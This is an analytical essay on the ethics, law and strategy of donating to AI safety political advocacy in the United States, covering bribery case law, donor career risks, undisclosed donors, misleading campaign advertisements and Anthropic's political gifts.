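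These are good questions, but Dickens's criteria tend to favor groups that publish a lot over groups that work discreetly, even if the discreet ones change more laws. He says he finds protests easier to judge than lobbying because most information about lobbying comes from the lobbyists. He also didn't estimate the probability of enactment or say what would make him end his support, so his 2025 review gives him little to check the grant against. He could fix this by forecasting, for example, whether the AI Risk Evaluation Act will get a committee vote by the end of 2028 and how much the group's letters will change the odds.

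### Spreading money or concentrating it

A donor with $5,000 should normally give all of it to the best option, because a gift that small will not use up a group's best opportunities. A large donor may do better by splitting the money. Suppose the first $1 million given to a group raises its bill's chances by 2 percentage points and the second by only 1. Splitting $2 million between two such groups with equally valuable bills adds 4 points in total, while giving it all to one adds 3. But if each group needs $2 million a year before it can employ a capable team, splitting the money achieves nothing. A minimum of that size is realistic, since the Center for AI Policy needed at least $1.6 million a year.

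Teles and Schmitt advise building a portfolio because campaigns often fail. Leicht adds reasons specific to AI. Nobody knows which politicians will control the next AI bill, and different politicians will listen to different people. A Republican might talk to a donor who cares about AI safety but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist might refuse to meet any group with ties to AI companies. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate has to appeal to several of these camps.

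He also argues that concentrated money attracts opposition. When a few similar groups do most of the spending, opponents can easily identify them and raise money against them, and each network feels obliged to fight wherever the other does. The New York race fits this pattern. After winning it, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). No one has tested whether having more funders would provoke less opposition, and voters who dislike AI money might object just as much if it came from ten groups instead of two.

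Leicht takes seriously the case for concentrating money, which is that one well-funded strategy can put enough pressure on the right people. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot build a majority against labour unions and child safety groups, so donors should back the coalition that includes those groups. Leicht replies that extra money buys little in fiercely contested races, and that getting politicians everywhere to care about AI safety should come before winning a few expensive seats. This is a good argument against putting 57 per cent of a network's independent expenditures into one primary, as Public First did, but a weaker one against backing a single legislative coalition, since the broad alliance against preemption won in July 2025 and again that December.

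Funding rivals can also be self-defeating. In June 2026, a donor who supported both ARI and a group in favour of the Great American AI Act would have paid for both sides of the same fight. Leicht would welcome some of that conflict, because he thinks no AI safety policy has yet proved clearly best. A donor who is surer which policy they want can avoid funding both sides by comparing each group's written minimum before giving. Groups that approach different parties with different arguments may still accept the same bill.

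Leicht advises people who expect to become rich to announce, before they have the money, what they would fund. Lobbying groups take time to recruit trusted staff and build a reputation, and a group that starts just before a major vote will probably be too late.

### Career costs for donors

Government employers can look up a job applicant's donations to candidates and political committees. The main guide for AI safety donors on how this can affect their careers is *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, which draws on conversations with experts and people who have been through government hiring. It estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 per cent harder to join the federal civil service under the Trump administration. Screening civil servants this way is illegal and, according to the guide, probably not systematic. The guide also says donations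 matter little for technical posts below leadership level.

The risk is greater for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom every administration chooses partly for loyalty. The guide repeats a story about someone who missed out on an important post because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Giving to both parties does not make a person look neutral. To make up for an old donation, a person may have to give about five times as much to the other party and convince people that their views have changed.

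The 20 per cent figure is a guess and the $25 story is second-hand. One reader of Neyman's post thought donors worry far too much, and noted that JD Vance had criticised Trump harshly before becoming his vice president. But Vance is a famous politician whose support was valuable to Trump, while an unknown applicant for a junior post has less to offer.

How much the career risk of donating matters depends on the donor's plans. Suppose a donor had a 2 per cent chance of taking an important government job, and giving $3,500 to Bores would have cut that chance by a tenth. The donor would have lost 0.2 percentage points to add about 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, so the gift made sense only if his seat was worth more than 20 such jobs. Neyman guessed that Bores in Congress would be worth substantially more than ten careers in AI governance, though perhaps less than a hundred.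 By that estimate, the decision was close for this donor but easy for someone with no interest in government work.

Neyman similarly told most AI researchers with no recent record of giving to Democrats that a $250 gift was not worth the harm to their careers, and that they should give a large sum or nothing. The career guide advises people seriously considering policy work under a Republican administration not to give at all, except for some who would give at least $10,000 over two years, all of it to Republicans.

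People who may want a government job can still support a law by giving to a lobbying group. Such a gift usually stays private, so it is much less likely to hurt their chances than a gift of the same size to a candidate. According to the guide, however, a public connection with the AI safety movement may now be a bigger obstacle to a government job than party affiliation.

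## The ethics of lobbying and donating

A donor may give money to a candidate because the candidate supports an audit law, but offering the money in return for the candidate's vote on that law is a bribe. The difference can be hard to see when donors judge their giving by specific requests, because a note of which member should sponsor which bill, and by when, can look like the terms of a deal.

### Where support becomes bribery

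The federal bribery statute, the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a public official with intent to influence an official act. It also covers a promise to give something of value to someone else, so an offer to pay for a super PAC's advertisements could count. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. A lesser offence, with a maximum of two years, covers a reward given "for or because of" an official act, even if the official has already performed it.

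A ban on giving with intent to influence would cover much of ordinary politics if read broadly, since most donors hope to affect what politicians do. The courts have narrowed it. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator who supported foreign-trained doctors working without having passed the state's licensing exams. During his 1984 campaign, he told the doctors' lobbyist that running was expensive and that he had heard nothing from the doctors. They gave him cash four times. He then sponsored a law that let experienced doctors get permanent licences without the exams, and they paid him again two weeks after it was enacted.

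A jury convicted McCormick of extortion after the judge told it that a contribution was voluntary only if the donor expected no benefit. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that, without force or threats, an official who takes a campaign contribution commits extortion only by explicitly promising an official act in return. Legislators constantly raise money from people who benefit from their bills, and the Court thought this unavoidable as long as private money pays for campaigns. It expressly set aside "ethical considerations and appearances."

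In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed what counts as an official act. Virginia's governor, Robert McDonnell, and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his nutritional supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted events. The Court unanimously vacated the governor's convictions because arranging a meeting is not by itself an official act. An official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that can be "put on an agenda, tracked for progress, and then checked off as ...".

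The legal definition of an official act is almost a definition of a testable legislative ask. An aim such as "safer AI" is probably too broad to be the subject of an official act, just as "Virginia business and economic development" was in McDonnell's case. A vote on the FRONTIER Act is specific enough. A precise ask is therefore easier to check, but a payment for it is also easier to prosecute.

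Courts have had more trouble deciding how explicit the bargain must be. P.G. Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati council member who planned to run for mayor, told FBI agents posing as property investors that he could deliver the votes for their project, then accepted $20,000 from them for his political action committee. In *United States v. Sittenfeld* (2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction by two votes to one, holding that both sides must clearly understand the deal but need not put it into words. The majority said that a donor who leaves with "vague hopes" has not paid a bribe, but that a gift that makes a politician promise to keep an existing campaign pledge could be one.

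The case ended without settling the law. President Trump pardoned Sittenfeld in May 2025, the Supreme Court vacated the appeal judgment in April 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio dismissed the charges that August (*United States v. Sittenfeld*, 2026). But the appeal judges had relied on older decisions that the pardon did not affect, so a careful donor should assume that an unspoken understanding can be enough for a conviction.

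Congress's ethics rules are stricter than the criminal law. House guidance quoted by the campaign finance group Campaign Legal Center (2025) bars members from accepting any contribution that the donor links to an official action, even if no one proposes an exchange. If a donor writes "thank you for cosponsoring" on a cheque, the member may have to return it.

### Pledges, questionnaires and scorecards

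The table applies these rules to advocates' common methods and shows where the risks probably lie. A group that wants to operate close to the legal limits needs a lawyer.

| Practice | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Giving to a candidate who already supports the ask | Lawful, if the gift does not buy or secure the promise |
| Sending all candidates the same questionnaire and publishing the answers | Lawful, though a 501(c)(3) must not use it to favour anyone |
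| Asking a member to promise to vote for a bill | Lawful, if no money depends on the answer |
| Publishing a scorecard of past votes | Lawful, with the same limit for a 501(c)(3) |
| Telling candidates how much a signed pledge is worth | Close to an explicit exchange |
| Paying a set sum to every member who votes yes | Probably a bribe if offered before the vote, and possibly an illegal reward if paid afterwards |
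| Telling a member that gifts will stop unless the member cosponsors a bill | Links money to an official act, and may be an attempted bribe |

A donor can safely keep a private forecast before giving, such as a 40 per cent chance that a member will sponsor a bill. If the donor sends that forecast to the member's fundraiser, it starts to look like an offer of money for sponsorship. The law firm Steptoe advises lobbyists and executives to be careful when they discuss fundraising alongside substantive policy. The simplest precaution is for a group to have different people ask for votes and arrange donations, and for neither to discuss the other's work.

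Outside such exchanges, the law leaves donors a lot of freedom, and parties recently gained more. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), six justices struck down limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. They held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. Access, gratitude and a donor's "mere expectation or hope" do not count as such an exchange. A donor may give a party committee the legal maximum and hope that it helps a particular candidate, but if the donor directs the money to that candidate, it counts towards the much lower limit on direct gifts. According to National Law Review, the three dissenting justices warned that parties could now serve as alternative campaign accounts for their candidates.

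### The objection from political equality

A voter can tell a candidate "I will vote for you only if you back the audit law" without anyone calling it bribery. The legal scholar David Strauss, in *Corruption, Equality, and Campaign Finance Reform* (1994), argued that much of what seems corrupt about campaign money is a problem of inequality. Everyone has one vote, but some people have thousands of times as much money as others. If that is right, a donor can obey every bribery law and still do something objectionable.

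The best-known statement of the ideal at stake is in John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), which holds that political liberties must have their "fair value". This means that citizens should have a roughly equal chance to influence decisions and hold office, whatever their wealth. Thomas Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) distinguishes several ways in which money can defeat this ideal. Donors can buy legislators' votes, which is the only one of these that bribery law covers. They can also decide which candidates can afford to run, and shape what the public hears. Business owners can also influence governments through their power to invest elsewhere.

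AI donors mostly use the other means. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future about as much as 7,100 people could legally give one candidate. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the network's backers were "a really small group of people that wants to make a very big splash". His description also fits Public First Action, which got half of its $80 million from one company. Both networks spent millions in a Manhattan primary in which few of their donors could have voted.

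The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that government may not restrict speech to equalize political influence. That rule covers only what the state may forbid, so it doesn't settle what a wealthy person ought to do.

The objection loses some force if the money brings the law closer to what most people want. Brad Carson of Public First points to polls in which more than 80 per cent of American adults favour rules for AI safety and data security. But that majority may not support a particular audit requirement, let alone a ban on superintelligence. Voters also rank AI low among their concerns, so donors who make it a leading issue in a primary are deciding what voters should think about, even if most voters agree with them.

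### How well the replies work

Defenders of political giving say that persuasion is legitimate however much it costs. The US Supreme Court agrees, and says it is central to democracy that people support candidates who share their beliefs and that the winners respond to those supporters. This defense works well for lobbying that depends on argument. For example, ControlAI's staff wrote to British parliamentarians who did not know them, and about half of those they briefed signed the campaign statement, though an unconvinced MP could refuse without losing anything.

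Lobbying is harder to defend when money decides who gets to make the argument. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, senior congressional officials were more willing to meet people they knew to be donors. Officials may still decide each question on its merits, but they are less likely to hear from people who have not donated. An advocate can check how far this applies by asking whether the office would have listened to the same case from someone who had never donated.

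Another reply is that staying out leaves lobbying and donating to opponents. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Carson said his side had to engage because the AI industry was trying to repeat the crypto industry's success. Leicht makes a broader version of this argument in his essay on AI safety money. He admits that planning how to make such money succeed may seem undemocratic and elitist, and says he does not like "the moral aesthetics" himself. But he thinks AI politics will attract a lot of money even if every safety donor abstains, and that donors can only influence where it goes.

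This is a good reason to answer an attack. If Leading the Future spends $8 million against a legislator for writing a safety law, voters are better informed if someone can afford to defend the law. It is a weaker reason to attack first or to outspend the other side two to one, since opponents can then use it to justify spending more. It does not excuse secrecy, because a group can name its donors and still advertise. People who say they would prefer less money in politics can show they mean it by supporting reforms that would limit their own side.

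The last reply is that the risks are grave enough to justify using lawful methods one would rather see abolished. If an AI catastrophe could kill millions of people, many of them children or foreigners with no vote in American elections, a donor might reasonably think preventing it matters more than a small loss of political equality. Elected legislators would also still have to debate and pass any law the donor wanted.

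But sincere opponents can make much the same argument. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argues that America must win a technological race with China and must not surrender its future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Someone who believes that losing the race would endanger free societies also thinks the stakes are enormous. A rule that lets people spend without restraint whenever they feel strongly enough would allow both networks to do so. Donors may care about the interests of children and foreigners, but nobody chose them to represent those groups.

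Grave risk is a more convincing justification for political spending when outsiders can check the evidence for the risk and the donor picks the least objectionable method that would work. A grant for legal drafting, or for briefing legislators of both parties, raises fewer problems than a $15 million advertising campaign in one district. If the cheaper work would improve the law as much, the risk does not justify the advertising.

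### Advertisements about something else

Leading the Future exists to influence AI law, but its early advertisements were about other subjects. The network spent nearly $750,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York, it spent $1.1 million in the first phase of its campaign against Alex Bores, attacking his past work for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The Los Angeles Times reports that the network deliberately copied this strategy from the crypto industry.

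Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said in the network's defense that it was "trying to be helpful in a campaign" instead of always talking about its own issue. This argument has some merit, because voters care more about prices and immigration than about AI law, and someone who wants a candidate to win will naturally mention the candidate's most popular positions. The network also didn't hide its purpose from reporters. Bores said its openness about opposing him over AI regulation had helped him.

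But many people who see an advertisement never read the news stories about who paid for it. The candidate and other politicians do know, and they learn that the real reason for the advertisement was AI, even though it gave voters a different reason to choose the candidate. If the candidate wins, the network cannot fairly say that the district voted for lighter AI rules, because nobody asked voters there about them.

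Bores called the attack's claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE. At least one person who paid for the attack was also unlikely to have shared its objection. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir and has backed the Trump administration's border crackdown. Donors can test an advertisement's sincerity by asking whether the group would still make the charge if the candidate agreed with it about AI. Donors to Public First should read the scripts of its advertisements and ask the same question.

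ARI faced a different criticism over its campaign against Trahan's draft AI bill. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and focused on its preemption of state laws, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral, but his description is specific enough to check against the advertisements.

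Bullock's legal analysis partly supported ARI's published case against the draft, and that case offers a defence of the warning about children. The warning was relevant if the preemption clause would have voided state laws that protect children from chatbots. People also don't expect an opponent's advertisement to list a bill's good points.

The defence justifies the subject of the advertisements better than it justifies how strongly they make their point. For the clause to lead to a child's death, a court would have to strike down a state law, a company would have to relax its safeguards, and a chatbot would then have to contribute to the harm. Each step is uncertain. ARI could support the claim "This bill could void your state's chatbot law" with legal argument, but pictures of a vigil suggest a much more direct connection between the clause and a death.

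ARI's silence about the safety provisions also matters more than a labour union's would, because many people rely on an AI safety group to tell them whether a bill would make AI safer. They could easily have concluded that this one contained nothing worthwhile. ARI could have said that the draft's audits were worth having but that the draft gave up too much to get them. That would have been a weaker slogan, but it would have been more accurate and would have shown Trahan which part of her bill to change.

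Groups should also be honest when they recruit. If a group advertises a petition mainly to collect email addresses, it should tell people that they are joining a mailing list. It should not later present everyone on the list as a supporter of its bill.

### Secret donors

Public First Action demands that AI companies be open about their models, but it does not name most of its own donors. In the spring of 2026, the publication Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the group's gifts to its super PACs came from donors the public could not identify. It concluded this because Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, and Anthropic's money could not go to elections. The sum later grew to about $24 million.

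The group declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had openly given $500,000 to one of the PACs. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that doesn't show that it is ethical.

A better defence is that disclosure can hurt donors. They can lose a government job because of it, and people in AI may also fear retaliation from an administration that has clashed openly with Anthropic. These fears are a reasonable argument for keeping a $250 donation private, but a weaker one for a $1 million donation meant to influence an election, because voters have a much stronger interest in knowing who is behind the larger gift.

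Secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments for letting people spend freely. When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the party spending limits in June 2026, it reasoned partly that disclosure now offers strong protection against corruption because anyone can look up donations online. Disclosure does not provide that protection if the record shows only the name of a nonprofit.

Leading the Future does better on disclosure, since the super PAC names all its donors, but it is not fully open. It funds an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave personally, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms.

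Public First Action could fix most of the problem without a new law by funding its super PACs only from donors who agree to be named, and keeping anonymous gifts for research and lobbying. It could at least publish how much of its election money comes from people who work for or invest in AI companies. Some donors would probably leave, which would show the group how much of its support depended on secrecy.

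### Anthropic's gifts and its motives

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, and the company's announcement mentioned no restriction. In July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence an election. According to Citation Needed, employees had themselves given the super PACs about $3.2 million by late June, including $1 million from Amodei.

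In the February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was donating because AI was advancing faster than policy and because opponents of regulation had far more money. It denied that the policies would benefit the company, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". By July it was also asking for independent evaluation of models, civil penalties, and a way for government to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

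Citation Needed notes that critics, whom it does not name, think Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a more political charge in a post quoted by 404 Media, accusing the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. He cited its opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53. Those positions show that Anthropic wanted state regulation, which it had said openly, but not why.

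The charge of self-interest is easier to judge one policy at a time. Some policies on Anthropic's list would clearly help it. It wants action against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. It also wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. Transparency rules would burden it less than competitors that do not already publish their safety practices. But it wants those rules to apply only to companies with the most powerful models, so they would not protect it from small start-ups. Its support for a government power to block releases is hard to explain as a commercial strategy, because that power could delay its own most valuable products.

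A company can also endorse a strict rule at little risk to itself when the rule is unlikely to pass. Anthropic's position will be more informative if a bill that could really block releases gets close to a vote, and the company either keeps supporting it or starts asking for exceptions.

The industry donors on the other side have a more obvious commercial motive. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has billions of dollars invested in AI companies, and Brockman helps to run one. They may sincerely believe that light national rules are best for the country, but such rules would also make them richer.

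A self-interested donor can still back a good law, so a voter or legislator should judge a bill by its text rather than by who funded its supporters. Donors' motives matter more for what an advocacy group doesn't do. An organisation that gets half its money from one AI company may hesitate to criticise that company or to oppose a bill the company supports. Other donors could ask Public First Action for an example of a policy on which it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

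### Duties that come with measuring results

Judging advocacy by the laws it produces gives groups a reason to exaggerate. If the group in the earlier invented example offers donors "an 11 per cent chance of an audit law", the claim may be true, but the law had an 8 per cent chance without their money. An honest group gives both figures and says who estimated them. After a win, it also names the other groups whose work mattered. Exaggeration can harm the cause by drawing money away from a group that would have used it better.

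Fundraising announcements are especially prone to treating donations as political success. When Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, Carson said in a statement reported by Axios that the project to counter opponents of regulation "is winning". The money showed that donors were enthusiastic, but the group should have said that Congress had not enacted the safeguards they wanted.

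A donor who cares mainly about one law may also overlook what else a candidate would do. Reuters reports that Public First Action backed Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who turned against the moratorium, in her campaign for governor of Tennessee. A donor who agreed with her about state AI laws might strongly disagree on other subjects. A conservative donor would face the same problem with Scott Wiener or Alex Bores. The office a candidate seeks also matters, because a governor can sign or veto state AI bills but cannot vote on preemption in the Senate.

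Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI law would do 100 units of good and that electing a certain candidate would raise its chance of passing by 1 percentage point. The expected good is 1 unit. If electing the same candidate would also add 3 points to the chance of another law that does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.5 units, and the donor should not help. The size of the donation does not change this conclusion, because it scales the expected good and harm equally. People will disagree about the figures for other issues, but leaving those issues out treats their harm as zero.

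The hardest duty to keep is turning down a law that would look like a success. Suppose a group has promised its funders federal audits by the end of 2028. That autumn, the only bill that can pass requires no audits and would preempt Illinois's audit law. The staff know that a new statute would help them renew their grant, and few donors will read the preemption clause. If the bill falls below the minimum the group wrote down before negotiations began, the group should oppose it and report that it missed its target.

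Funders can make it easier for an advocacy group to refuse a bill that falls below the agreed minimum. They can promise that refusing will not count against the group when its grant comes up for renewal, and they can ask to see the bills it turned down as well as those it helped to pass.
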